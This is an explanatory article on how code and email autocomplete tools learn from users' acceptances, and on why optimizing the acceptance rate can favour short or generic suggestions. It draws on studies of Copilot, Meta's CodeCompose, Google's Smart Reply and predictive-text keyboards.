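# How autocomplete trained on acceptance drifts toward short, generic suggestions

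## How autocomplete tools collect acceptances and learn from them

Autocomplete tools predict what a person is about to type and offer the text first. In email programs they finish sentences. In code editors they finish lines and functions, and lately they also propose changes to code that already exists. Large language models power most of these tools now, and the volume is considerable. GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, handled over 61 billion successful requests for inline suggestions in 90 days, according to VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026). (VS Code is Microsoft's code editor.)

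Vendors log whether users accept each suggestion, and many tune or retrain their models on the log. But a suggestion that is easy to accept isn't necessarily useful. A closing bracket is nearly always right but saves almost no time, while a user may reject a twenty-line function that could save ten minutes because one line is wrong. Rewarding a model for acceptances can therefore make it drift toward short, generic suggestions. Whether this happens depends on what the tool logs and how the vendor uses the log in training.

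### From typing pause to log entry

The older kind of suggestion is ghost text, which appears in grey at the cursor and is inserted when the user presses a key such as Tab. Ghost text can only continue what is already there, while a next edit suggestion changes existing code. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes how these edits were extended from code near the cursor to anywhere in the file. In an example from VS Code, a programmer writing a program about feeding penguins has typed `class Fa`. A ghost text model has to continue from those letters, so it offers `FastingPenguin`. A model that can edit replaces `Fa` with `Fish`, which suits the program better.

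When the programmer pauses, the client, the part of the tool that runs inside the editor, gathers context and sends it to the model. According to Microsoft's technical report on the current Copilot model, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), this context consists of the current file, snippets the programmer viewed recently, a record of recent edits, and the line with the cursor. The model returns one or more edits, or abstains by returning an empty response. The client then selects how to display the edit, waits 200 milliseconds before showing anything already in its cache, and withholds a suggestion that the user has just ignored in another form.

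When an autocomplete tool shows a suggestion, the user accepts it, dismisses it, or continues typing. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes each entry in Copilot logs from 2022 as a tuple $(t_i, A_i, P_i, S_i)$ of the time, the action, the prompt and the suggestion. In those logs, continuing to type counted as a rejection. Microsoft's 2026 metrics separate suggestions that users explicitly dismiss from those they ignore. Explicit dismissals are rare. In a test of the release version, developers dismissed 1.74% of the ghost text they saw.

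Most of the negative evidence in such a log is the lack of a response, which is ambiguous. The programmer may have disliked the suggestion, not looked at it, or found it useful and typed something similar by hand. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers go back over 1,096 suggestions and label what they had been doing at each moment, choosing from twelve states such as thinking or checking a suggestion. A model that predicted acceptance from the log alone was right 61.9% of the time. Adding the labels raised this to 83.6%, so acceptance depends partly on the suggestion and partly on what the programmer was doing.

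### What moves the acceptance rate

The usual summary of the log is the acceptance rate:

$$\text{acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{suggestions accepted}}{\text{suggestions shown}}$$

GitHub defines the rate this way for code completions on its customer dashboard. Its reports also include a broader count of acceptances that covers chat, where pressing the Copy button counts as an acceptance whether or not the user pastes the code anywhere. Two published rates may therefore count different things. Figures can also be inconsistent within one paper. Mozannar and colleagues report that 535 programmers accepted 33,523 of 168,807 suggestions, which is 19.9%, but state the rate as 21.4%.

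Better suggestions increase the number accepted, but so do changes that leave the model alone. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes an experiment in which engineers kept the model fixed but stopped the client from revealing ghost text progressively as it arrived. Accepted suggestions per user fell by 10.22% and shown suggestions by 6.51%, so the ratio of the two averages fell by about 4%. In another experiment, they switched to an older technique for speeding up the model's output, and suggestions took 11.44% longer to appear. Shown suggestions fell by 8.40% and accepted ones by 7.87%. Users were getting less out of the tool, but the ratio hardly changed because both numbers fell by similar percentages.

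It is easier to raise the acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions than by getting more of them accepted. Mozannar and colleagues estimated what would have happened had Copilot hidden the 52.9% of suggestions that looked least likely to be accepted, 91.3% of which users had in fact rejected. They calculate that the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to 45.6%, and they expect that to be an overestimate. It is, because their formula subtracts too few acceptances. Out of every 100 suggestions, the filter hides 52.9, and users had accepted 8.7% of those, or 4.6 suggestions. Subtracting them from the original 22.5 acceptances leaves 17.9 out of 47.1 suggestions, or 38%. The paper's formula instead removes 4.6% of the acceptances, which is about one suggestion.

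Even at 38%, the acceptance rate has risen by more than two thirds, while the number of suggestions users accept has fallen by a fifth. The suggestions themselves haven't improved. Users could still be better off, since reading bad suggestions takes time, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether they are.

Users can now also change how many suggestions Copilot shows, which is the denominator of the acceptance rate. *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) introduced a setting for how proactively Copilot offers suggestions, so a difference in acceptance rate between two teams may partly reflect their settings. GitHub now publishes a count of accepted and retained characters alongside the rate, as in *The road to better completions*.

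### Four ways the log feeds back

The least invasive use of the log is to train a filter, which leaves the language model unchanged. Developers train a small model to predict, from the context and the suggestion, whether the user will accept, and the client hides suggestions that score too low. The filter that Mozannar and colleagues built works in two stages. It first looks at the code and the user's last few actions, and skips generating a suggestion if rejection seems nearly certain. Otherwise it generates one and scores it. The full predictor was right 81.1% of the time on programmers it had not seen in training. Always guessing "reject" would have been nearly as accurate, since users rejected almost four in five suggestions, so the predictor is mainly useful for ranking suggestions from less to more promising. GitHub put a minimal version into Copilot, and GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient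 coding* (2023) announced improved "contextual filtering".

Supervised training changes the language model. Developers treat each accepted suggestion as the right answer to its prompt and adjust the model to make that text more probable. With $A_i = 1$ for an acceptance and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_\theta(S_i \mid P_i)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to suggestion $S_i$ after prompt $P_i$, training maximises

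$$\sum_i A_i \log \pi_\theta(S_i \mid P_i).$$

Training on accepted suggestions leaves out the rejected ones and everything the model never offered. The Copilot engineers found that recorded outcomes were a useful signal but did not guarantee a coherent, good training example, so they had a second language model vet the examples before using them for training.

A learned preference score uses the same prediction as the filter to choose between candidates. This method treats an acceptance as a preference for the suggestion over no suggestion. Developers fit a model to those preferences, have the language model write several candidates, and show the one with the highest score. They can also use the score as a reward in further training, so that the language model learns to write suggestions that score highly.

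Policy gradient training can do without the scorer. The model offers a suggestion $y$ in context $x$, the user responds, and the response becomes a reward $R$, for instance 1 for an acceptance and 0 for anything else. Training then moves the parameters in the direction

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward. Suggestions that do better than the baseline become more likely, and those that do worse become less likely. Averaged over many users, this climbs straight toward a higher chance of acceptance. Supervised training on accepted text is a closer relative than it looks: with $b = 0$, and on logs that the current model has just produced, the two methods take the same first step.

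Cursor, which makes a rival code editor, says it trains its autocomplete model on users' live responses in this way. Academic researchers mostly don't, presumably because few of them have millions of users. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software. The three code completion systems it discusses all derive their reward from existing code, for example from how closely the output resembles what a programmer wrote.

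Copilot's current model combines two of these routes. VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026) says the model is now available to paying users. Its engineers trained it with a policy gradient, using rewards from a grader that combined fixed checks, such as whether the code still compiles, with a language model's judgment against a list of quality criteria. Before that, they compared the grader's verdicts with records of what users had accepted or rejected, and over 24 rounds had an AI agent rewrite the grader's instructions to reduce the disagreements. Acceptances therefore influence the model indirectly, through a grader that also weighs correctness and necessity, so the published method does not simply maximize acceptance.

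### GitHub's policy on interaction data

In March 2026, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train its models on interaction data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. This data may include suggestions the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names, navigation patterns, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The policy excludes Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise customers.

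GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) summarises the legal terms, which give GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, a licence to train on both inputs and outputs. Opting out stops future collection. GitHub does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, but it treats prompts and suggestions from a session in a private repository the same as other interaction data.

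GitHub had already spent about a year training on data from Microsoft's own employees, and reports that this led to "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages." It gives no figures and does not say which training method it used. A higher acceptance rate does not necessarily mean the suggestions got better, because the rate would also rise if they merely got easier to accept.

### Retraining rounds and fixed points

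Any of these methods becomes a loop once a vendor repeats it. In each retraining round, the vendor deploys a model, logs how users respond, and trains the next model on that log. The next model's log then depends on what that model suggests. A model is a fixed point if training on its own log produces the same model again. An excellent model could be a fixed point. A degenerate fixed point is one that scores well on the training signal but is of little value to users.

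In a hypothetical example, 95 of every 100 suggestions are closing brackets, which users accept 90% of the time, and 5 are multi-line blocks, which they accept 40% of the time. The overall acceptance rate is 87.5%. The log now holds about 86 accepted brackets and 2 accepted blocks, so a new model that simply imitates the accepted text will offer brackets about 98% of the time. Its acceptance rate will be 88.9%. After another round, brackets make up 99% of suggestions, and the process approaches a model that offers only brackets and has an acceptance rate of 90%. Later models won't offer blocks again, because the log contains no blocks to learn from. The tool is then close to useless, since pressing Tab to insert one bracket takes as many keystrokes as typing it.

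The example is simplified. It ignores context and leaves out the other training data, graders and user experiments that real vendors rely on. No deployed product is known to have ended up this way. But the drift required only that users accept easy suggestions more often than useful ones and that the model be trained on its own accepted suggestions, and the score rose at every step. When does learning from acceptance make real suggestions worse while the score rises?

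## Why a shorter suggestion is more likely to be accepted

The bracket example assumed that users accept short suggestions more often than long ones, and there is a general reason to expect this. Suppose a user presses Tab only if they want every token of a suggestion. A token is the unit a language model writes in one step, usually a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Anyone who would accept the first six tokens would also accept the first five, but some people who would accept five will object to the sixth. So adding a token can't raise the chance of acceptance and may lower it.

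### Three ways to choose a length

Let $q_i$ be the probability that the user wants token $i$, given that they wanted all the tokens before it. The chance that they accept a suggestion of $n$ tokens is

$$a(n) = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n.$$

No factor is greater than 1, so $a(n+1) \le a(n)$. This holds for good models as well as bad ones, and the errors need not be independent. If every $q_i$ equals $q$, then $a(n) = q^n$.

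Accepting a suggestion of $n$ tokens saves the user from typing $n$ tokens, so the expected number of accepted tokens is $nq^n$. But the user also has to read the suggestion, whether or not they accept it. Suppose that reading costs 1.5 for the interruption plus 0.1 for each token, where 1 is the effort of typing one token. The net saving is then

$$u(n) = nq^n - (1.5 + 0.1n).$$

With $q = 0.95$, the numbers come out as follows.

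| Length in tokens | Chance of acceptance | Expected accepted tokens | Reading cost | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.95 | 1.6 | −0.65 |
| 5 | 77% | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 46% | 6.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 36% | 7.2 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 13% | 5.1 | 5.5 | −0.4 |

The figures for reading effort in this illustration are invented. A tool that maximizes acceptance would show one token at a time, which takes the user more effort than it saves. A tool that maximizes expected accepted tokens would show 19 or 20, which tie exactly. The net saving is highest at 15, because each token beyond that adds less than the 0.1 of effort needed to read it. The fixed effort of 1.5 affects whether showing anything is worthwhile, but not which length is best.

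A better model makes the mismatch worse. With $q = 0.99$, the net saving peaks at 78 tokens, where each suggestion saves the user the effort of typing about 26 tokens. The acceptance rate is still highest at one token.

The invented figures would be hard to replace with real ones. Mozannar and colleagues, who weigh reading time against typing time in their method for hiding suggestions, tried to predict from Copilot's logs how long a programmer would spend checking each suggestion. Their best predictor explained 13% of the variance, which they describe as not much better than always guessing the median.

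They also point out that a tool that maximizes acceptance should, if it can, offer a block of code one line at a time. When the model has written several lines that roughly match what the programmer wants, the first line is more likely to be right than the whole block. In the illustration, a 20-token block shown whole has a 36% chance of acceptance and takes 3.5 units of effort to read. Shown as 20 separate tokens, with the user correcting each mistake as it comes, the block produces 19 acceptances on average, a rate of 95%, but the user spends 32 units of effort on reading to avoid typing 19 tokens.

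Splitting the block also raises the total number of accepted tokens, from 7.2 to 19. So if the tool can keep interrupting, counting accepted tokens rewards splitting too. The count favors longer suggestions only if the tool gets one chance to make each suggestion.

### Errors come in clusters

Some tokens in real code are easier to predict than others, but the formula $q^n$ treats them all as equally risky. In *When Neural Code Completion Models Size up the Situation*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2, a small language model, after training it further on Java code. It got 14.5% of next tokens wrong. If the errors were independent, a 10-token completion would be entirely right $0.855^{10}$, or 21%, of the time. Two annotators judged 383 completions of up to 10 tokens, made at random places in the code, and accepted 46.7% of them.

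The annotators also accepted completions that did the same job as the original code in different words, but this seems to explain little of the gap, because they accepted only 4.2% of a separate sample of completions that continued from a wrong token. The more likely explanation is that errors cluster, so that many completions contain several mistakes and many others contain none. The 4.2% acceptance rate also gives some support to the assumption that one unwanted token is enough to get a short completion rejected, at least by annotators who could see the original code and were told to judge completions by its intent.

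If errors cluster, $q_i$ is close to 1 for most tokens and drops at a few decisions, such as which function to call. Extending a suggestion through the predictable tokens then barely lowers the chance of acceptance, but including the next decision lowers it more. A tool that maximizes acceptance would therefore tend to stop just before that decision, which may be where the programmer wanted help.

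Stopping early can still be right. Sun and colleagues built a controller that ends a completion when it predicts that the next token will be wrong. In one of their examples, it stops because the model can't predict which method to call. The programmer types `strip`, and the model continues from there. In five of the six settings, annotators accepted at least as large a share of completions with the controller as without it. But this controller learned from the correct code, so it is meant to cut only what is probably wrong. A model trained on acceptances might also cut correct code.

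### Ranking the beginnings of correct solutions

Mozannar and colleagues came close to answering this when they trained a model on the Copilot logs to predict acceptance from only the prompt and the suggestion, without the user's recent actions. The model was moderately accurate. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it would score the accepted one higher about 70% of the time.

They then applied it to HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. Each problem has a docstring describing what a function should do, and a correct solution. The solutions are at least two lines long, with a median of seven. For each problem, the candidate suggestions were the first token of the correct solution, then the first two tokens, and so on up to the complete solution. The researchers recorded which candidate the model scored highest.

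All the candidates came from a correct solution, so none contained a mistake. The complete solution was therefore always the best choice, and any preference for a shorter candidate came from the scoring model.

The researchers tried four prompts, namely the docstring alone and the docstring followed by the first one, two or three lines of the solution. (The paper defines the candidates as beginnings of the whole solution in all four cases. Presumably it means the part not yet in the prompt, since otherwise the suggestions would repeat code that was already there.)

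With only the docstring as the prompt, the model showed no bias toward short suggestions. The top-scoring candidate was about equally likely to end anywhere in the solution, and a statistical test found no departure from an even spread ($p = 0.53$). This is still a poor result, because the complete solution was always the right answer and the model did about as well as choosing a length at random.

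Once the prompt contained code, the top-scoring candidate was in the first fifth of the solution for over 60 of the 164 problems. An even spread would have put about 33 there. For at least 40 problems, the top-scoring candidate was just the first token.

The paper doesn't explain why the code in the prompt made such a difference. Perhaps Copilot tended to offer whole function bodies after a docstring and shorter pieces in the middle of a function, so the model learned different patterns for the two situations.

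The preference for short candidates was also fairly mild on average. Mozannar and colleagues divided each candidate's score by the highest score for the same problem and averaged the results by length. With one line of code in the prompt, the averages all fell between about 0.54 and 0.66. But a tool that ranks candidates shows only the highest-scoring one, so a small advantage in score can determine which one the user sees.

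The paper gives two limitations. The model learned only from suggestions that Copilot had shown, so some of the bias may come from Copilot having shown short ones. Maximizing acceptance would not remove that bias. The model also used embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize a text, and these may have biases that a fine-tuned language model would not share.

Many of the candidates also break off in the middle of an expression. Copilot probably showed few suggestions like that, so the model was scoring text that was rare in its training data. No programmer saw the candidates, so the experiment doesn't show that users would accept a lone `return` more readily than a finished function. It is evidence of which suggestions a learned model of acceptance scores highly, and that still matters for training because a vendor would optimize that score.

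Later work has sometimes overstated the result. For example, De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, cite it as showing that optimizing the acceptance rate leads to shorter and typically less useful suggestions. The original experiment ranked candidates once. It did not train a language model on the score or measure how useful the suggestions were.

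Their own live test, with 34 developers, suggests that a higher acceptance rate can come with lower quality. They compared four filters for deciding when to request a suggestion, and judged the quality of accepted suggestions by how closely each one resembled the code in the same place 30 seconds later. Filters with higher acceptance rates had lower resemblance scores, from 0.94 for the filter with a 0.62% acceptance rate down to 0.82 for the one with a 1.44% rate. Each filter's figures rest on a few hundred acceptances at most, though, and the test can't show the effect of length because all the suggestions were single lines.

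### Useless fragments and rough drafts

Real users don't accept every correct suggestion. When Mozannar and colleagues applied their full acceptance model to data from 21 programmers, the suggestions most likely to be rejected were single punctuation marks, such as a bracket or a colon, and the rest of a word that the programmer was already typing, such as `agonal()` to finish `diagonal()`. The researchers suspect that programmers didn't notice the punctuation marks, and that the word endings interrupted people who already knew what they were typing.

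Although these are the model's predictions, they count against the simplest version of the argument and suggest that the 90% acceptance rate for brackets in the earlier example is too high. The chance of acceptance probably rises with length at first, as suggestions become long enough to bother with, and later falls as mistakes accumulate.

It is easy to add this to the illustration. Suppose users overlook half of all one-token suggestions, a quarter of two-token suggestions, an eighth of three-token suggestions and so on. The chance of acceptance becomes

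$$a(n) = (1 - 0.5^n)\,q^n.$$

With $q = 0.95$, the acceptance rate peaks at 76%, for suggestions of four tokens. If users spend time reading only the suggestions they notice, a four-token suggestion saves them a net of about 1.3 tokens' worth of typing, compared with 3.9 for a 15-token suggestion. So users' indifference to fragments reduces the bias toward short suggestions but doesn't remove it. A tool that maximized acceptance would offer short, obvious phrases rather than single brackets.

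Users who accept imperfect suggestions are a bigger problem for the argument. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research that found two main ways of working with completions. In "accelerative" use, programmers know what they want and use the tool to get there faster. In "explorative" use, they look to the tool for possible approaches. Switching between the two takes mental effort, and programmers often accept a snippet first and check it later. Someone who works this way can accept a suggestion without wanting every token of it.

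Ansible Lightspeed completes code in Ansible, a language for automating the setup of computer systems. Its suggestions average about six lines. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that users initially accepted 65.9% of them. Users then deleted or heavily edited about a quarter of the suggestions they had accepted, and excluding those lowers the acceptance rate to 49.1%. Even the lower figure includes suggestions that users partly rewrote.

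How much this weakens the bias depends on which kinds of errors users tolerate. The table below compares three rules a user might follow, again assuming $q = 0.95$ and independent errors.

| The user accepts if | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| every token is right | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| at most one token is wrong | 91% | 74% | 40% |
| at most a tenth of the tokens are wrong | 91% | 92% | 95% |

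If users tolerate a fixed number of mistakes, acceptance still falls with length, but more slowly. If they tolerate a fixed proportion, longer suggestions do slightly better, because the share of wrong tokens in a long suggestion is more likely to be close to the 5% average. The argument for short suggestions therefore depends on users being strict, which is plausible for someone finishing a line they have already thought out, but less so for someone who wants a first draft.

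The illustration also leaves out the value of rejected suggestions. In an example from de Moor and colleagues, a suggestion that calls the right function with the wrong arguments reminds a programmer of a name they had forgotten.

### Length and acceptance in real products

If strictness were all that mattered, long suggestions should have low acceptance rates in practice. The published figures mostly don't show this.

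Tabachnyk and Nikolov (2022) report in *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* that developers at Google accepted 34% of multi-line suggestions and 25% of single-line ones. The accepted multi-line suggestions averaged 73 characters, compared with 21 for single-line ones. Each multi-line suggestion shown therefore yielded about 25 accepted characters on average, nearly five times as many as a single-line suggestion.

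But Google's tool offered long suggestions selectively. After writing one line, it used learned thresholds to decide whether to write another. Presumably it continued mostly where the code was easy to predict. In the $q^n$ model, a suggestion of 40 tokens that are each 99% likely to be right has a 67% chance of acceptance, while one of 10 tokens that are each 90% likely to be right has a 35% chance. So long suggestions can be accepted more often than short ones, even though shortening any one of them would raise its chance of acceptance.

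Meta's figures have a similar problem. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company added multi-line suggestions to CodeCompose, its internal coding assistant. Developers accepted single-line and multi-line suggestions at the same rate, about 29%. Multi-line suggestions made up 16% of those shown and 42% of the characters accepted, so an accepted multi-line suggestion contained, on average, nearly four times as much text as an accepted single line. The tool offered multi-line suggestions automatically only at certain places, such as the end of a block of code or just after a line that opened a new function. These may be places where a longer suggestion is easier to get right, or where programmers are more willing to read one.

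Adding multi-line suggestions increased the share of keystrokes that the tool saved from 9% to 13%, and a better language model later raised it to 17%. The acceptance rate did not reflect the improvement from adding multi-line suggestions, because users accepted single-line and multi-line suggestions at the same rate, 29%.

Some users' comments fit the argument about beginnings. One developer at Meta reported that the first lines of a suggestion were often quite good, but that it then became "a bit too ambitious" and added code they didn't want. Good first lines don't raise the acceptance rate if the developer rejects the whole suggestion. The opposite fault, incomplete suggestions, appeared in Copilot's trials in 2026.

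Long suggestions also take longer to generate, so users may type past them before they appear. At Meta, the median multi-line suggestion originally took 2,000 milliseconds, compared with 440 for a single line. The number of suggestions shown per user dropped when Meta introduced multi-line suggestions, then recovered as engineers cut the delay to 750 milliseconds and added an indicator that a suggestion was coming. Because users can accept only the suggestions they see, slow generation can skew the acceptance log toward short ones even if users like long ones just as much.

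*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of accepted and rejected suggestions. It covers about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company over six months. The accepted suggestions did not differ significantly in length from the rejected ones, whether measured in lines or characters.

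The study counted a difference as significant only if it passed a statistical test and was large enough. The researchers measured size with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random accepted suggestion is longer than a random rejected one, minus the probability that it is shorter. They treated values between −0.147 and 0.147 as insignificant. Leaving ties aside, the accepted suggestion could have been shorter in 57% of pairs without the difference counting as significant. The result rules out a strong overall relationship between length and acceptance in this company's data, but a modest one in either direction is still possible.

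The paper's discussion nevertheless states that accepted suggestions are significantly longer than rejected ones. That claim is based on a different measurement, the average length of all the suggestions a developer had received over the previous week, which was higher for accepted suggestions than for rejected ones. This means developers who generally received longer suggestions accepted more of them, perhaps because of the kind of work they did or how they had set up the tool. It doesn't mean that a given developer was more likely to accept the longer of two suggestions.

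In the Copilot data, by contrast, Mozannar and colleagues found that the suggestion's length and Copilot's confidence in it were the two most important inputs to their full model for predicting acceptance. They measured importance by how often the model used each input, which doesn't show whether longer suggestions were accepted more or less often.

These figures compare different suggestions in different places, so they don't refute the argument, which is about a suggestion and its own beginning in the same place. None of these studies tested that directly, but a vendor could do so by cutting short a randomly chosen half of its finished suggestions and seeing which half users accept more often. If users are strict, they should accept the shortened suggestions more often, at least until those become too short to be worth pressing Tab for.

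## Why generic suggestions win, and how they make writing more generic

A suggestion can be long and still be generic. "Thank you for your email, I will get back to you as soon as possible" has fifteen words and would suit almost any message. Rewarding acceptance can favor such text even where it doesn't favor short text, because many users will tolerate a generic suggestion. That makes it a safe choice when the tool can't predict what the user wants.

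Suppose a colleague asks for comments on a draft by Thursday. The user is equally likely to agree, decline or ask for more time, and the email doesn't indicate which. The tool can suggest a specific reply, such as "Sorry, I'm away until Friday," which is ideal in one of these cases and useless in the other two. Or it can suggest "Thanks, I'll take a look," which the user would accept 60% of the time. Suppose also that an accepted specific reply saves three times as much effort as the generic one, because after the generic one the user still has to write the real answer later.

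| What the tool shows | Chance of acceptance | Effort saved if accepted | Average effort saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bland reply | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| One specific reply | 33% | 3 | 1 |
| All three specific replies | 100% | 3 | 3 |

If the tool shows one suggestion and maximizes acceptance, it will offer the bland reply, even though a specific one would save more effort on average. Better information about the user changes this only if it gives a specific reply more than a 60% chance of being right. If the tool maximizes the effort saved instead, a 20% chance is enough for it to offer the specific reply.

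The conflict disappears in the last row because a tool that can show three replies doesn't have to guess which one the writer wants. Email programs often have room for several replies, but ghost text usually offers one continuation.

### "I love you" and "I don't know"

Google ran into this problem while building Smart Reply, a feature that offered up to three short replies to an email. According to Google's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), an early prototype suggested "I love you" in reply to seemingly anything. The engineers had trained it to generate likely replies, and "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are all very common in email, so the prototype defaulted to them when its confidence was low.

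*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes several corrections, one of which was to lower the score of any reply that would suit many different messages. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", this removed "Yes!" from the ten highest-scoring replies. But it also removed "What time?", and the new top ten all meant yes.

The engineers therefore grouped replies by intent and allowed only one from each group. They also found that the model strongly favored positive replies. When the leading candidates included a positive reply but no negative one, the system searched again among negative replies and put the best one in third place. For the meeting, users saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow."

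When Smart Reply's engineers switched off the diversity step and showed the three highest-scoring replies, the click-through rate fell by about 7.5%. Variety was therefore good for clicks as well as for users, though this result doesn't carry over to a tool that shows one suggestion at a time. The successor system in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) still had a separate diversity stage.

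Researchers building chatbots had a similar problem with generic replies. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a model on film subtitles and found that its top answer to "What is your name?" was "I don't know." Li's thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), explains that dull replies all resemble one another, unlike specific replies.

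Suppose 4% of people answer the question with "I don't know" and the other 96% give one of a hundred equally common names. Each name then has a probability of just under 1%, so "I don't know" is the most likely single reply, even though nearly everyone gave a name. A model that always chooses the most likely reply will answer "I don't know" every time, even if its probabilities are exactly right. Only 0.45% of subtitle sentences contained "I don't know", but four stock replies, two of them containing that phrase, made up 32% of the model's output.

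Li and colleagues' remedy was to choose the reply $T$ to a message $S$ that maximizes

$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T),$$

where $p(T)$ is the probability of the reply regardless of the message and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for common replies. With $\lambda = 1$, this is the mutual information between this message and this reply. It measures how much more likely the message makes the reply. If "I don't know" makes up 1% of all replies and each name 0.01%, the question makes "I don't know" 4 times as likely and each name 96 times as likely, so a name wins.

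The penalty also lowers the scores of ordinary fluent language, and at first it led to ungrammatical replies. The researchers fixed this by penalizing only the first few words. They also tried a second version that generates a long list of candidates and reranks them using $p(S \mid T)$, the probability of the message given the reply. Both versions change only how the system chooses a reply, not the training objective.

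On the subtitle data, the first version more than tripled the number of distinct words as a share of all words generated, from 0.0056 to 0.0184. Human judges preferred the second version to the original model on Twitter conversations, but they had been told to favor specific replies.

A specific reply can still be wrong. When a Twitter user asked how long it took to learn a drill, the original model produced "I don't even know", and the reranked one produced "Like 2 weeks ago!!", which answers "when" instead of "how long". In the name example, the system still has to guess among a hundred names. Correcting for blandness could therefore lower the acceptance rate of a tool that shows one suggestion. In the table, the rate would fall from 60% to 33%.

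### From likely replies to acceptable ones

Neither of these problems came from training on acceptances. Smart Reply's prototype had learned from replies people had typed, and Li and colleagues used subtitles and tweets. Both groups used likelihood training, which makes a model assign high probability to the text in its training data. Google's product announcement, *Computer, respond to this email* (Miklós, 2015), then told users that the replies they chose or ignored would help improve future suggestions. Miklós credited feedback from Google's staff with getting rid of the suggestion "I love you".

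Learning from users' choices probably does remove suggestions like that one, since few people want to send it to a colleague. But it would keep "Sounds good", because people are happy to send it. Switching from likelihood training to training on acceptance makes the model favor replies people will accept over those they write most often.

Training on acceptance also has an advantage over training on likelihood. A model that predicts exact wording splits the probability between "I'll be there" and "I will be there", but a user who would have typed one will usually accept the other. So training on acceptance should help specific replies that differ only in wording, but not replies that differ in meaning, such as the hundred names.

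Since 2016, models have become far larger and use more context, so they can tell more situations apart. Developers also usually tune them on human judgments after likelihood training. "I don't know" is no longer the typical failure, but tuning on human feedback doesn't guarantee variety. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarizes a 2023 experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people who wrote with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback, produced essays that were more alike and less varied in words and content.

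Newer models still fall back on common answers when they lack information about the user. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) gave writers in India and the United States ghost text from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model. When Indian participants wrote about their favorite food, the first dish suggested was always pizza or sushi, and when they wrote about a festival, the first suggestion was always Christmas. The suggestions became Indian once the text included Indian context.

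Specific suggestions can also become more popular when the system has more information about the writer. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), matching suggestions to a writer's style increased the share of AI text in the finished text by about five percentage points, and writers felt more ownership of it.

### What suggestions do to the writer

A suggestion can also change what the user writes. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) tested this in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* with 109 people, who each wrote captions for twelve photographs on a touchscreen keyboard. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the captions and never showed any for another four. For the remaining four, it showed them only when the model's confidence was high enough, which the researchers had calibrated to happen about half the time.

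They called a word predictable if it would have been among the three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. Because this measure depends only on the text, they could also apply it to captions that people wrote without suggestions.

| Suggestions | Words per caption | Predictable words | Unpredictable words | Predictable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.6 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 55% |
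| Always | 13.9 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 61% |
| Only when confident | 13.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 57% |

Suggestions reduced the number of unpredictable words in each caption by about one (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.6 for the keyboard that always showed them). The increase in predictable words was smaller and could be due to chance. Hiding the lower-confidence suggestions didn't reverse this drop in unpredictable words.

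Arnold and colleagues think that some writers accepted a suggested word in place of a more specific one, such as "man" for "hitter", and that others skipped a word. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" on the keyboard, taps it and never types "green". The researchers found at least one opportunity for such a skip in 69% of the captions that people had written without suggestions. That makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that people skipped words for this reason.

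Like the email tool in the table, the model had no access to the photographs, so its suggestions could not reflect the color of a particular court or shirt. The researchers told participants to be specific and accurate, and promised a bonus for the best captions. When asked which keyboard had been most helpful for accuracy, specificity and speed, participants still chose the one that always showed suggestions 206 times and the one without suggestions 20 times. A vendor that asked its users would probably not learn that anything was missing.

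These suggestions were single words, but ghost text is often a phrase or longer. Arnold (2020) reports in his dissertation that phrase suggestions made writing even more predictable.

Agarwal and colleagues' experiment is closer to current tools. Their 118 participants each wrote four short texts, and 65 of them saw suggestions of up to ten words. These writers accepted 12.3% of the suggestions, yet suggested text made up an average of 53% of the Indian participants' essays and 42% of the Americans'. Suggestions can therefore have a large influence on a text even when writers accept few of them.

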